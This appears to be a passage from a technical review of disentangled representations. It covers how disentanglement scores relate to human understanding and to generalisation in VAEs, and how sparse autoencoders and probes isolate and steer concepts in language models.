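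Ross and colleagues could compute disentanglement scores only for artificial data, where the factors are known. For dSprites they included a model whose latent variables are the true factors, and required 90% agreement for a match:

| dSprites model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Images matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |

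The models rank in the same order in every column, and completion rates gave the same order on a second artificial dataset, of curves made from a line and a sine wave. But the gaps between scores don't match the gaps in how well people did. The VAE's MIG of 0.09 is almost as low as 0.03, yet people matched more than three times as many images with the VAE. Even with the model that had perfect scores, people failed on a quarter of the images. Three models per dataset are too few to say what a MIG of 0.3 would mean for a user.

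The same study gives a reason to be wary of latent traversals, the main evidence for disentanglement on 3D Chairs. In a different task, people saw an image along with traversals or sets of example images and judged whether one latent variable was low, medium or high. This task did not clearly separate good models from bad ones. With example images of the artificial curves, people were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. Participants who described their strategy said they matched pictures without working out what the variable meant. Angles were especially hard because the lowest and highest values look almost the same, as they would for a chair's azimuth.

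### Unseen combinations of factors

Someone who understands a model's slant and thickness variables would expect to combine them freely, even in ways rare in the training images. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) tested this on MNIST by removing certain combinations, such as thick 7s or narrow 0s, and retraining the model. The retrained model could still reconstruct the missing kinds of digit. But the paper did not test an entangled model for comparison, and Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* that one might have done just as well.

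Montero and colleagues therefore compared models with different degrees of disentanglement. They trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and 3D Shapes, and left out images in three ways:

| What they left out | Example from dSprites | Could the models reconstruct it? |
|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the factors | small ellipses at certain angles in one corner | yes |
| Every image with a certain pair of values | all squares on the right | no |
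| A range of values of one factor | all shapes on the right | no |

The degree of disentanglement, measured with DCI, did not affect which tests the models passed, but it did affect how they failed. When the target was a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew a different shape that had appeared there in training.

Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder directly on the true factor values. Its latent variables were perfectly disentangled by construction, but it still couldn't generate combinations of factors that were missing from the training data. This is strong evidence that disentangled latent variables are not enough to generate new combinations. The decoder also has to learn to treat the variables as independent, and nothing in its training forces it to do so for the missing combinations.

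Mahon and colleagues object that reconstruction tests the decoder, whereas a disentanglement score describes the encoder. In their own test, they removed all images with a certain shape and size, such as the smallest squares, and trained a VAE on the rest. They then trained a classifier to read shape and size from the latent variables and applied it to the missing combination. Here are some of the accuracies on 3D Shapes, rescaled so that chance is 0:

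| Model | Shape, unseen combination | Shape, random test images | Size, unseen combination | Size, random test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 33.0 | 96.3 | 67.7 | 96.9 |
| β-TCVAE | 29.4 | 96.5 | 77.5 | 96.8 |
| FactorVAE | 0.9 | 89.5 | 6.4 | 95.7 |
| MTD (trained with labels) | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 100.0 |

All the models did well on random test images and much worse on unseen combinations. On dSprites, every model was at chance for shape. The classifier may be partly responsible because, like the models, it was trained without small squares, so it could have learned to rule out squares whenever an object is small. Mahon and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter much because a linear classifier usually did even worse. But a linear classifier could also do worse because the latent variables encode shape nonlinearly.

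Unlike Montero and colleagues, they did find a relationship with disentanglement. This table shows how strongly each score correlated with accuracy on unseen combinations:

| Score | All three datasets | 3D Shapes only |
|---|---|---|
| SNC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| NK | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.73 |

These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because an encoder may recognise a new combination that the decoder can't draw. A high score may therefore be a better sign that a model can read factors off images than that it can generate new images. The figures for all three datasets may partly reflect differences in difficulty between datasets. A correlation also only shows how the models rank, not how well they perform, and the β-VAE still lost about two-thirds of its accuracy on shape.

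Other work has mostly been discouraging. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) describes a study of 17 learning approaches that also reported evidence against the idea that disentanglement helps models handle new combinations. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) cites two studies of VAEs in which disentanglement had either no relationship with this ability or a negative one. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), encoders are often unreliable on images outside the range of their training data, however disentangled their representations are. One VAE with perfectly disentangled factors had no well-defined way to encode a cube in a colour it had not been trained on. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and handling new combinations as unclear.

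On MNIST, a score averaged over ordinary test digits is weak evidence of how a model handles digits that are both very thick and very short. The β-VAE generated an armchair with an office-chair base, which is an encouraging example of a new combination, but one image can't show how often such combinations work.

### Features of language models

Language model researchers have a similar problem. A language model represents a sentence internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number often has several meanings. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, hoping that each feature will stand for one concept. A probe, which is simpler, is a classifier trained on labeled examples to detect a known concept in the activations.

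Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether sparse autoencoders and probes isolate concepts known in advance. They generated about 380,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, all labelled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They ran the tests on two fairly small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

The SAE features scored high on modularity and explicitness but low on compactness. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe typically needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. The features would count as well disentangled if judged by modularity alone.

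Mueller and colleagues then changed the features to see what happened, a procedure known as steering. For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest normal value. Probes on the model's last layer measured the effect on every concept. The selectivity of a feature is the change in its own concept value divided by the sum of the changes in the values of all the other concepts:

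| Type of SAE | Pythia-70M, mean (best feature) | Gemma-2-2B, mean (best feature) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| SSAE | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unintended changes add up to about 3.4 times the intended one. Because that sum includes seven to nine other values, the average unintended change is a little under half the intended one, which is still much larger than the modularity score suggests. An increase to five times the normal maximum may exaggerate the side effects, much as an extreme latent traversal can make a VAE look more entangled than it is for ordinary images.

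When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. Two features can therefore act separately inside a model even though each changes several concepts in the output.

SSAEs had this problem too, despite a guarantee of identifiability. They learn from the differences between the activations for pairs of sentences, and a theorem shows that they can identify the concepts that change. Their MCC was among the best of the SAEs and stayed steady even when two concepts were perfectly correlated in the training data. But steering an SSAE feature changed other concepts considerably, as the table shows.

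The rotation problem seen with digits and chairs applies to any unsupervised method, and an SAE's preference for sparse features is an assumption that may not suit the concepts. Labels help when the concept is known beforehand, and in this study probes identified concepts much better than SAEs unless the concepts were almost perfectly correlated. Tests also need to measure several concepts at once, because a test of sentiment alone would miss a change in tense, just as a test of slant alone would miss a change in width.

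The gap between detecting a concept and controlling it is probably larger in language models than in VAEs. A VAE's encoder and decoder train together on the same latent variables, so a variable that detects slant usually changes slant too. An SAE is trained on the activations of an already trained network, and the rest of that network may not use a feature in the way its activity suggests. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found little overlap between the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output. If that is generally true, a disentanglement score for input features is very weak evidence about control.

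The numbers themselves don't carry over. The four concepts and the artificial sentences are much simpler than ordinary text, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a language model uses. Checking the result of a change is also harder in a language model. Anyone can see whether a digit leans further to the right, and Morpho-MNIST can measure the angle, but researchers working on language models often need another trained classifier to measure the change, and that classifier can make mistakes.
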